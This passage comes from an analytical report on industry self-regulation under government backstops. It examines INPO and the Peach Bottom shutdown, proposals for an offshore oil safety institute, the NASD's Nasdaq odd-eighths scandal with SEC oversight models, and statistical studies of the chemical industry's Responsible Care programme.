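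GAO also pointed out that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. Members must still follow its most important recommendations, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). If a member does not comply, INPO can raise the matter with the member's chief executive or board, or have the utility appear before INPO's own board. Unlike FINRA, the stockbrokers' body, INPO does not work under a federal supervisor. The NRC endorses some of INPO's programmes but regulates the plants directly.

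### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a twelve-page history of INPO's dealings with the company. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers believed that head office might overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO explained these findings to the chief executive and the chief operating officer. It returned ahead of schedule in December 1985, found the same problems and gave the plant a 5. The executives were so defensive at the closing meeting that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 an INPO team visited again, and Pate met both executives privately about an incident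 in which operators had mishandled the control rods. Pate wrote again in May. After an inspection in October the grade improved to 4.

The NRC was giving similar warnings. In June 1986 it described "sloppy work practices" and complacency in an assessment, and it fined the company $200,000, as it later testified (NRC 1988). In November its chairman met privately with the company's chief executive.

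The company replied with improvement plans and a reorganisation. It also hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operating shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to management, without result, and then went to the NRC. The NRC confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty and that their supervisors knew. It ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. People the company later interviewed described video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

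By then INPO had been warning the company for 27 months. Pate's chronology attributes the shutdown order to the reports of sleeping operators, which the contractors had taken to the NRC, and nothing in it suggests that INPO knew about the sleeping beforehand. The chronology therefore doesn't support the claim in *Changing Business as Usual* that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown.

The company still resisted after the shutdown. In August 1987 it sent the NRC a recovery plan. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well win approval, but that the company had not changed its basic approach to running reactors. In September the executives told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant, not at head office, but the commissioners did not accept this. INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. At the closing meeting the chief executive asked, in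 effect, why INPO was bringing up all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted.

In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation" and blamed corporate management. Operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but nobody at head office appeared to have suffered. INPO asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Rhodes (1988), a Pennsylvania utility commissioner, wrote that INPO also asked for the letter to be made public. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and several other top executives also lost their jobs.

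The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history. The 1986 fine had been less than a thousandth of that total cost. The NRC had moved up the enforcement pyramid from a small penalty to closure with very little in between.

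The Peach Bottom case made INPO's threat to go over an executive's head credible, although it gave INPO no new legal power. Before then, an executive could receive a bad grade, promise a plan and carry on. Afterwards, every chief executive had seen a letter from INPO help end careers at the top of a large utility. By the commission's account, the industry concluded that INPO had "a great deal of clout".

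But when Pate wrote the letter, the reactors had been idle for nine months and needed the NRC's permission to restart. The company had ignored bad grades while its reactors were running, but a hostile report that the NRC's chairman was about to read would have been hard to ignore.

INPO exercised its own judgment. It was prepared to call the recovery plan inadequate even if the NRC approved it. Pate also complained that the company was adding layers of outside monitors because it thought the NRC wanted them, and that the monitors would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge. A company that fears its regulator may do what looks good to the regulator, and INPO knew enough about running reactors to object.

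### Was it the government?

Rees calls INPO's method "communitarian regulation", in which an industry's members develop shared standards of conduct and hold each other to them. Rees argues that INPO's authority grew with the NRC's support, and that its private pressure works partly because the NRC stands in the background with powers that INPO lacks. Peach Bottom fits this argument well, but the argument is still a judgement based largely on interviews, and people in the industry can't know how they would have behaved without an NRC.

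The NRC was also less frightening than this explanation seems to require. The watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that since 1984 the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring anything of operators. In 1985 one of the NRC's own commissioners accused the majority of "open hostility" to the agency's regulatory mission. The NRC was inconsistent, too. When security guards at Peach Bottom were found sleeping on duty two decades later, again with management's knowledge, the NRC imposed almost no sanction, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

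A lenient agency can still be worth fearing if its rare penalties are large enough. A 2% chance of a shutdown like Peach Bottom's has an expected cost of $5 million, or twenty-five times the 1986 fine. Executives may not make this calculation, and they can easily ignore a small risk until a similar company is hit, which may be why a single shutdown had such an effect on other companies.

The most popular rival explanation is that shared fate would make utilities police each other whatever the NRC did. There is good evidence for this. Public reaction to Three Mile Island helped stop the industry from expanding for three decades, and Germany completed a phase-out of nuclear power after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. However, much of the harm that the other companies fear would come from governments, so shared fate is partly a fear of government action. Shared fate also gives utilities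 a reason to discipline a careless member without giving them a way to do it. It did not get Philadelphia Electric to change between 1984 and 1987, though that company had as much to lose from an accident as any other.

The industry's structure helped with that. Twenty-six chief executives can meet in one room, know each other and run similar plants, so they can judge each other's excuses. The railroads' private agreements collapsed under nearly opposite conditions. In INPO's early years, most utilities also had no rivals in the territories where they sold electricity, so they had little reason to keep secrets from each other. Many plants have since moved into competitive markets without leaving INPO, so the lack of competition probably mattered more for starting INPO than for keeping it going.

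Devanney, a critic of the NRC, credits insurance, arguing that federal law in effect made the plants insure each other and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get coverage. This explains why utilities stay in INPO better than it explains why they obey it, since Philadelphia Electric's insurer had arranged to receive INPO's reports from November 1984, and the worst ones came after that.

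These explanations are compatible, and this case can't show how much each one contributed. Peach Bottom shows only that determined executives could ignore good advice from their peers until the government closed the plant.

A better test may come from the dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, that now want to build new kinds of reactor. They are more varied than the old utilities, and most have never built a reactor. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. That is one company's explanation, but it is what one would expect if firms look to the regulator before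 deciding how much to do voluntarily.

Meanwhile, the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes changes that cut the agency's routine inspection hours by 38%, and gives the industry's improved performance as one reason. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm's good conduct weakens the case for regulating it, and something similar seems to be happening here. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's own. Resident inspectors will stay at every plant, so the NRC will still gather its own information, but less of it.

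### What the safety figures can show

According to James Ellis, a former head of INPO, plants' output rose from 63% of the maximum to 92%, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year at a typical reactor to none, and workers' collective radiation exposure fell to a sixth of what it had been. However, in its chapter of the 2026 national report, INPO mentions a worsening trend in emergency shutdowns in 2024, which it traced largely to a few equipment systems.

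The improvement was large and lasting, but it does not establish how much the NRC contributed. INPO and the NRC's reforms followed the same accident and both covered every plant in the country, so there are no American reactors with INPO but no NRC to compare. Operators also gained experience, and equipment improved. Utilities had commercial reasons to run their plants well too, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive's estimate in Camacho's article. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, but it did not settle how much INPO's influence depended on the NRC.

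The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 100 reactors run for 40 years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year. The expected number of meltdowns is 0.4, and the chance of none is about 67%. If the risk were five times as high, the expected number would be 2, but the chance of none would still be about 14%. Four decades without a meltdown make it unlikely that the industry is very dangerous, but that is too short a record to tell a good system from a slightly better one.

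Ellis, who had every reason to be proud of INPO, wrote that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

### An INPO for offshore oil

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people. President Obama's commission investigating the disaster looked closely at INPO as a model. Its co-chair, William Reilly, said that summer that any similar industry body would supplement strong federal regulation, as Claims Journal (2010) reported.

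The commission had some evidence that regulation mattered. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. That overlap makes the comparison more useful than the nuclear figures, because it partly controls for differences between companies. However, working habits also differ between the two regions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation.

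American regulators had relied heavily on the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote technical standards for the industry and lobbied for it. The Interior Department adopted many API standards as federal regulations. An industry representative told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost any operator could already manage. For years API also resisted a rule requiring every company to show that it had a complete safety management system. The department announced that rule only after the blowout.

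The commission recommended a safety institute with expert inspectors, the support of chief executives, and audit scores that might go to boards and insurers. It was to be separate from API. The commission also thought that government should do several things an institute could not:

- It should keep its own power to set and enforce rules, and treat the institute's inspections as an addition to its own.
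- It needed much more technical expertise, though it was unlikely ever to match the industry's. In testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee the commission added that the regulator needed political autonomy.
- It could make membership a condition of drilling. The oil under the outer continental shelf belongs to the public, so the government can write such a condition into its leases.

The commission used coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations, as one of its warnings about leaving out the regulator. After political opposition blocked regulation, the Environmental Protection Agency left utilities to manage the waste under a voluntary plan. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

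The commission did not expect a copy of INPO to work offshore. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while rigs move between very different sites and belong to companies ranging from global corporations to small independents. Oil companies also compete with each other, so they might not want a rival's engineers inspecting their equipment. They also worried that cooperating on safety could expose them to antitrust claims.

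API rejected the criticism. Van Ryan (2011), in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, quotes an API director who accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". Nuclear utilities, by contrast, had concluded from Three Mile Island that the public would judge all of them by a single incident, fairly or not.

In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside API. Petroleum News reported that the center would use API's own recommended practice for safety management, which federal regulators had recently made legally binding by adding it to their rules, and that independent certifiers would carry out audits. But the center lacked the independence from the lobby that the commission had called essential. Five years later, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil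 and Gas Operations* still urged the industry to create an independent safety organisation, and suggested doing so by separating the center from API.

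## Stockbrokers: FINRA under the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Unlike INPO, it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can overrule it at almost every step. Few industries have a government backstop so fully written into law, which is partly why some people have proposed a "FINRA for AI".

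### The shotgun behind the door

When Congress created the SEC in 1934, it left the stock exchanges to police their own members, as they had long done. The SEC's second chairman, James Landis, let Wall Street "regulate itself", according to Time's *Intellectual on the Spot*. This left an old guard around Richard Whitney in charge of the New York Stock Exchange.

William O. Douglas, who became chairman in 1937, wanted the Exchange to hire a paid president from outside. When talks broke down, he threatened to take control of the Exchange. In February 1938 its lawyer remarked that Douglas would presumably go ahead with his own programme. "You're damned right I will," Douglas replied, according to the SEC Historical Society. The Exchange reorganised itself that year, but it was also under other pressure, including the failure of Whitney's firm in March and the exposure of his embezzlement, which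 discredited the old guard.

Douglas wanted the exchanges to take the lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door, loaded, well-oiled, cleaned", hoping never to use it. The libertarian Cato Institute quotes the remark in a critique of the resulting system.

Many brokers traded "over the counter", meaning directly with each other instead of on an exchange. Jennings recounts that they had no self-regulatory body until 1938, when the SEC and the industry together promoted one. The Maloney Act of that year provided for such bodies under SEC supervision, and in 1939 the industry organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

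A broker's registration with the SEC generally takes effect only once the broker has joined a self-regulatory organization (SRO), as former SEC commissioner Daniel Gallagher explains. Nuclear utilities stay in INPO for reasons of reputation and insurance, but a stockbroker who leaves the SRO system loses the right to do most business. Compulsory membership stops firms from free riding by staying out, but it doesn't help when all of an SRO's members prefer weak enforcement.

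### What the SEC can do

The main powers are in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*:

- The SEC must approve most changes to an SRO's rules before they take effect. If it misses its deadlines, the law treats the change as approved.
- It can add to, change or delete most SROs' rules itself.
- It can review an SRO's penalties, on appeal or on its own initiative.
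- It can censure an SRO that fails to enforce the rules without a good reason, restrict its activities, suspend it for up to a year or revoke its registration. It can also remove the SRO's officers and directors.
- It can act directly against a brokerage firm. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, it can suspend the firm for up to a year or revoke its registration.

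When the SEC reviews an SRO's penalty, it can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty but cannot increase it. Appeals therefore protect brokers from an SRO that is too harsh but do nothing for investors when an SRO is too lenient. Nobody appeals a case that the SRO never brought, so the SEC has to find out about leniency some other way before it can correct it.

Congress added the milder sanctions in 1975. Until then, the SEC could do little to a failing SRO except end its registration or write new rules, and it rarely acted. This was close to what Scott calls a broken pyramid. The SEC was also short of staff, with numbers falling from 1,723 in 1941 to 666 in 1955, and by 1961 self-regulation on the American Stock Exchange had almost collapsed. Between 1980 and 1992, the SEC took action against SROs four times, and one case ended with a $2 million penalty for a clearing company.

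### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s the NASD both owned and policed Nasdaq, the second-largest stock market in the United States. Trading on Nasdaq went through dealers called market makers. Each dealer quoted a price at which it would buy a share and a higher price at which it would sell one. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors. Dealers could quote most shares in eighths of a dollar. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $125 at a spread of an eighth and $250 at a spread of a quarter.

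A dealer usually filled its own customers' orders at the best prices quoted on Nasdaq, even when another dealer had quoted them. A dealer that narrowed the spread therefore cut every competitor's profit but won little extra business.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined the quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If dealers use only even eighths, the spread cannot be narrower than 25 cents.

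Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) showed in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* that on the 27th, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began using odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The press coverage may not have been the only cause, since an NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads at a meeting on the 24th. But the dealers could hardly have cut their spreads so much overnight if their costs had required the wider ones.

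Some economists thought the pattern could have arisen without collusion. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed it to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to favoured dealers regardless of who quotes the best price. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, agreed that competition in such a market need not push spreads down to cost, but showed that avoiding odd eighths could also help dealers coordinate.

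The SEC's report of August 1996 has better evidence, because its investigators could demand the dealers' records and listen to thousands of hours of their taped telephone calls. They found an unwritten rule that if dealers in a share were quoting gaps of three-quarters of a dollar or more between their own buying and selling prices, they should all quote only in even eighths. Dealers followed the rule in more than 80% of Nasdaq's main domestic shares. One trader with 35 years' experience testified that, economically, there was "no earthly good reason" for the practice. A dealer who broke the rule might get abusive calls, or find that others refused to trade with them.

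On Instinet, a private system whose prices the public could not see, the same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally for the same shares. This is hard to explain innocently. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that, but peer pressure was enough to maintain the rule among the more than 500 firms that made markets on Nasdaq. This pressure, much like the kind INPO uses to make utilities safer, kept prices up.

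### What the NASD knew

In June 1990 the NASD's trading committee discussed the unwritten rule. One member called it an "ethic", and two others said that anyone who narrowed a spread would get telephone calls asking why. The committee decided this was a matter for a New York traders' association, which had told members in its newsletter the year before that breaking the rule was unethical.

In a 1992 memo, a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price. Top management received the memo but did not investigate. The next year *Forbes* reported the telephone calls, and the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." When Christie and Schultz published, the NASD publicly denied the allegation and paid for research to discredit it. Its contract with one economist let it block publication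 of the results by paying $1,000.

The SEC blamed this partly on who ran the NASD. Dealers dominated the committees that wrote trading rules, and the staff could not bring a disciplinary case until a committee of members approved it. The NASD asked member firms to rate its inspectors. It also competed with the New York Stock Exchange for company listings, so it treated wide spreads mainly as a commercial problem.

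The NASD acted vigorously when its dealers wanted it to. The dealers disliked some small firms' heavy use of an automatic system for small orders, so the NASD ran special inspections of these firms, set up a telephone line for reporting violations, and delayed membership applications from newcomers likely to trade in the same way. It pursued dealers who refused to trade at the prices they had quoted much less actively. It brought two such cases against the larger firms in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993, two in 1994, and thirteen in 1995, when the SEC was investigating.

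### What the SEC found out, and how

The SEC opened its formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994, after Christie and Schultz's study, a series of class action lawsuits and months of bad press. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) credit the publicity around the study's finding with launching both the SEC's investigation and the Justice Department's. The SEC had had all the legal power it needed since 1975, but it lacked information, or perhaps the curiosity to look for it. A 1963 study for Congress had already found over-the-counter dealers refusing to honour their quotes, sharing information about customers and blackballing one another. The SEC's investigation was thorough, and in its report the SEC accepted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

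Two finance professors could find the pattern without anyone's permission because dealers published their quotes. Outsiders in most industries would not have such data, and INPO, for example, keeps its grades secret. A supervisor that waits for outsiders to report failures will hear mostly about those that show up in public data.

The SEC censured the NASD but did not fine it. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings, and committed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle the class actions, so private lawsuits were also a threat to them, and cost them more than the SEC did. The SEC was never very likely to revoke the NASD's registration, because it would then have had to police thousands of firms by itself.

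The settlement and the NASD's own reforms changed who made decisions at the NASD. The NASD put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. Its staff no longer needed the members' permission to bring a case, and professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary hearings. The NASD also agreed to build an audit trail recording each order from receipt to execution, so inspectors could check what a dealer had done without relying on the dealer's own description.

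Another reform relied less on enforcement. New order handling rules, phased in from January 1997, required Nasdaq's public quotes to include better prices from customers and from private systems such as Instinet. An ordinary investor's order could now narrow the spread, and there were too many investors for dealers to telephone each one to complain. This probably did more to end the unwritten rule than extra inspectors could have, although this kind of reform only works where competition can solve the problem.

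### Why an SRO left alone enforces too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) shows that control over enforcement can give market power to a group of firms that otherwise compete. This is a better explanation of the Nasdaq case than free riding, which can't explain why the dealers cooperated so well.

In their model, a customer hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment. The investment returns either a high amount or a low one, and *D* is the difference. Only the agent sees the result, so after a high return the agent can report a low one and keep *D*. There are two ways to prevent this. The customer can promise a success fee *f* for reporting a high return, or a regulator can investigate a share *p* of all low reports and take everything from an agent who lied. If *u*(*x*) is the value the agent puts on an amount of money *x*,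 the agent will be honest when

*u*(*f*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *u*(*D*).

The left side is what a broker earns by being honest, and the right side is the value of stealing *D* multiplied by the chance of not being investigated. More investigation therefore lets customers pay a smaller fee. An SRO that cares only about its members has a reason to investigate rarely, because doing so keeps fees high.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assign numerical values to this for a laboratory test. The high return is 200 and the low return is 20, so *D* is 180, and *u* is proportional to the square root function. With no investigations, the agent must receive the whole 180. If the SRO investigates 32% of low reports, a fee of about 83 is enough, and if it investigates 67%, a fee of about 20 is enough.

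The SRO investigates some low reports because most customers would put their money elsewhere if they had to pay 180. On these numbers, about 15% of customers invest when nobody investigates, 37% when the SRO investigates 32% of low reports, and 50% when it investigates 67%. The agents do best at the middle rate, where fees are still high and enough customers remain.

In the next version of this example, a government that cares only about customers can also investigate. Investigating a case costs 40 if the government does it and 10 if the SRO does, and customers bear the cost either way. Each cell below gives the payoff to the SRO's members, then the payoff to customers.

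| | Government investigates none | Government investigates 32% | Government investigates 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRO investigates none | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| SRO investigates 32% | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| SRO investigates 67% | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

If the government can't step in, the SRO investigates 32% and its members get a payoff of 17. Now suppose the government sees what the SRO does and then decides whether to investigate too. If the SRO investigates 32%, some government investigation raises the customers' payoff from 7 to 9, so the government steps in and the members' payoff falls to 10. If the SRO does nothing, the government investigates 67% and the members get 8. If the SRO itself investigates 67%, the government has no reason to add anything and the members get 11, the most they can now get. The SRO therefore investigates just enough to keep the government out.

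The government never investigates anyone, yet its presence has roughly doubled the SRO's effort, which is something like what Douglas hoped for. The threat is credible because the government would want to act if the SRO did less. But an outside observer cannot easily tell successful deterrence from government inattention, since the government does nothing in either case.

People who played the two roles in Van Koten and Ortmann's laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicts. This is modest support for the model, because the experiment set the payoffs according to the theory. It tested whether people can think one move ahead, not whether real SROs face such payoffs.

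### When the government can't see the SRO's effort

The model assumes that the SRO acts as one body for all its members, so it leaves out free riding. It also assumes that the government is neither captured nor short of money, that investigators never make mistakes, and that customers understand how much protection they have. The model leaves out reputation too. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) includes it and finds that an SRO's investigations can weaken the penalty that a bad reputation would otherwise impose, leaving customers worse off.

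The most important assumption for Nasdaq is that the government sees the SRO's effort before choosing its own. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, drops this assumption and gets the opposite result. An SRO that can announce one policy and carry out another has an incentive to do so. In the table, if the government believes a promise of 67% and stays out, the SRO can quietly investigate 32% and earn 17 instead of 11. A government that expects this will not trust the promise. In the only stable outcome, the SRO does nothing and the government investigates 67%. Both sides then do worse, with payoffs of 8 and 6 instead of the 11 and 13 they could have had.

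The SEC was in roughly this position. It could read the NASD's rules, which required dealers to honour their quotes and report trades within 90 seconds, but it could not so easily see how seldom the NASD enforced them. In 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. Investors did worse than in van Koten's model, because the SEC did not assume that the NASD was slacking and so did not compensate for it.

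Van Koten proposes a fairly light remedy. The government need not inspect every firm, but it should check that the SRO does what it has announced, and punish the SRO if it doesn't. Without such checks and penalties, the government's power to approve an SRO's rules is of limited use.

### FINRA and its critics

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a prominent broker, confessed to a fraud that early reports put at $50 billion. *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* (Irwin, 2012) treats it as a failure of both FINRA and the SEC. This time the SEC could not blame a lack of outside information, because the analyst Harry Markopolos had sent it detailed warnings for years. Its staff had failed to follow them up properly. The Nasdaq inquiry began because outsiders had made the problem too public to ignore. Madoff's case suggests that even a good private warning may achieve much less.

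Other critics think FINRA has too much power. In *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, Peirce argues that FINRA is no longer really self-regulatory, because its governance does not make it answer to the industry as an SRO would, and that it also lacks the public accountability of a government agency. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, complained in a comment to FINRA that FINRA sets its own agenda, salaries and budget. Libertarians who oppose copying FINRA in other industries make similar points.

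This is nearly the reverse of the SEC's complaint in 1996, and it is partly a result of the reforms. Taking control away from the dealers made capture by them less likely but weakened the case for calling the body self-regulatory. Peirce's criticism has some force, though it understates the role of the SEC, which can rewrite FINRA's rules and remove its directors. It is harder to judge from outside whether the SEC watches FINRA closely enough to use those powers.

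It is also hard to measure how well FINRA does its job, because a year with many penalties might mean strict enforcement or widespread misconduct. Recent legal scholarship focuses more on whether FINRA is fair to the people it punishes. Tierney (2024), in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, examines orders that bar people from the industry. Tierney thinks they may well be justified while the law defers to SROs, but questions whether they are always proportionate and whether existing legal protections are adequate. In a constitutional challenge by the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

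## Chemical plants and air polluters: what the statistical studies found

Every American reactor operator belongs to INPO, and a broker can do little business outside FINRA, so neither industry has enough non-members for researchers to measure what membership adds. The chemical industry does, because its safety programme took in only roughly a third of American chemical plants. Since 1987, plants inside and outside the programme have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures, so researchers could compare the two groups year by year.

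### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. American polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant could tell one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and even the largest companies could do little about this alone.

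The industry's answer was Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that trade associations impose on their members. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop date its introduction to the mid-1980s and count versions of it in 45 countries by 2000. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash notes in a National Academies volume that an association that makes membership expensive may lose members, because firms can enjoy many of the benefits of its lobbying without joining.

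The American programme had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not specify the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

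Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside the company had to check. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had expelled no one. Its board consisted of chemical executives, one of whom described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on each other.

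The association relied instead on embarrassment, holding thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could press lagging ones to improve. INPO also embarrasses chief executives in front of their peers, but it has its own inspectors and is backed by the NRC. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care, whose members were tempted to free-ride.

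### Who joined, and who improved

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990, and about 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each year, they estimated how much a plant would be expected to emit given its size and industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

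King and Lenox first asked which firms joined. Large firms, firms that mainly made chemicals, and firms whose names business students recognised in a survey were more likely to be members. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier lines of business.

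Economists call this adverse selection. It happens when a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want because outsiders can't tell good ones from bad. Suppose membership halves a company's chance of losing a pollution lawsuit, because the company can say it followed accepted practice. Losing would cost $50 million, and membership costs $1 million a year in dues and paperwork. A clean company with a 2% yearly chance of losing a lawsuit would save an average of $500,000 a year, so it stays out. A dirty company with a 10% chance would save $2.5 million, so it joins. If the association could make the dirty company spend another $2 million a year on cleaning up, joining would no longer pay.

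Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses adverse selection, free riding and moral hazard. Moral hazard here means that a firm makes less effort after joining because membership protects it from criticism. Adverse selection and moral hazard call for different remedies, since screening applicants would keep out bad firms but would not stop members from reducing their efforts later.

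King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join, but this tendency did not grow over time. Dirty firms did not rush to join in the later years, and clean ones did not leave to protect their reputations. The study may also have overstated the tendency. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. They may also have produced more per worker, which would have the same effect because the study measured a plant's size by its number of employees.

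From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their lines of business. King and Lenox also compared these years with the three before the programme and found that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2.

This evidence against the programme is weaker than it looks. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself at other times, which removes any fixed differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. However, that test had little data on the programme's effect, because only the few firms that joined or left during the period could provide it. Their models also explained less than a tenth of the variation in how fast firms improved. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed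 them down.

Another difficulty is that the programme may have affected firms outside it. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn attention to non-members, which would then have had to clean up faster. If so, a comparison of members with non-members counts this benefit against Responsible Care.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Because the whole industry improved, members' own figures are weak evidence of the programme's effect. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, for instance, lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants but gives no figure for non-members.

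The programme did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical firm's accident did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, and less once the programme existed. King and Lenox explain why reputation may be a poor basis for an industry association. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, so their association has to address overfishing. Pollution hurts chemical companies mainly by damaging public opinion of them, so their association can try to improve that opinion without reducing pollution.

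### More pollution, fewer accidents

Any comparison of members with non-members must account for why firms join. The programme will look less effective than it is if firms that find it hard to cut pollution join for help or to deflect scrutiny, and more effective than it is if firms that were going to clean up anyway join for the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect the outcome only through their effect on whether a firm joins. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make it worthwhile for Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so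 the programme is a plausible cause of any change in pollution there.

The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining offset roughly four years of reductions.

The size of this effect depends on how it is measured. In the earlier draft, which measured air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants, the average effect was not statistically significant and could have been anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the same firm's other plants. In both versions, members' plants did not become noticeably cleaner because of the programme, and this conclusion is safer than the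 15.9% estimate.

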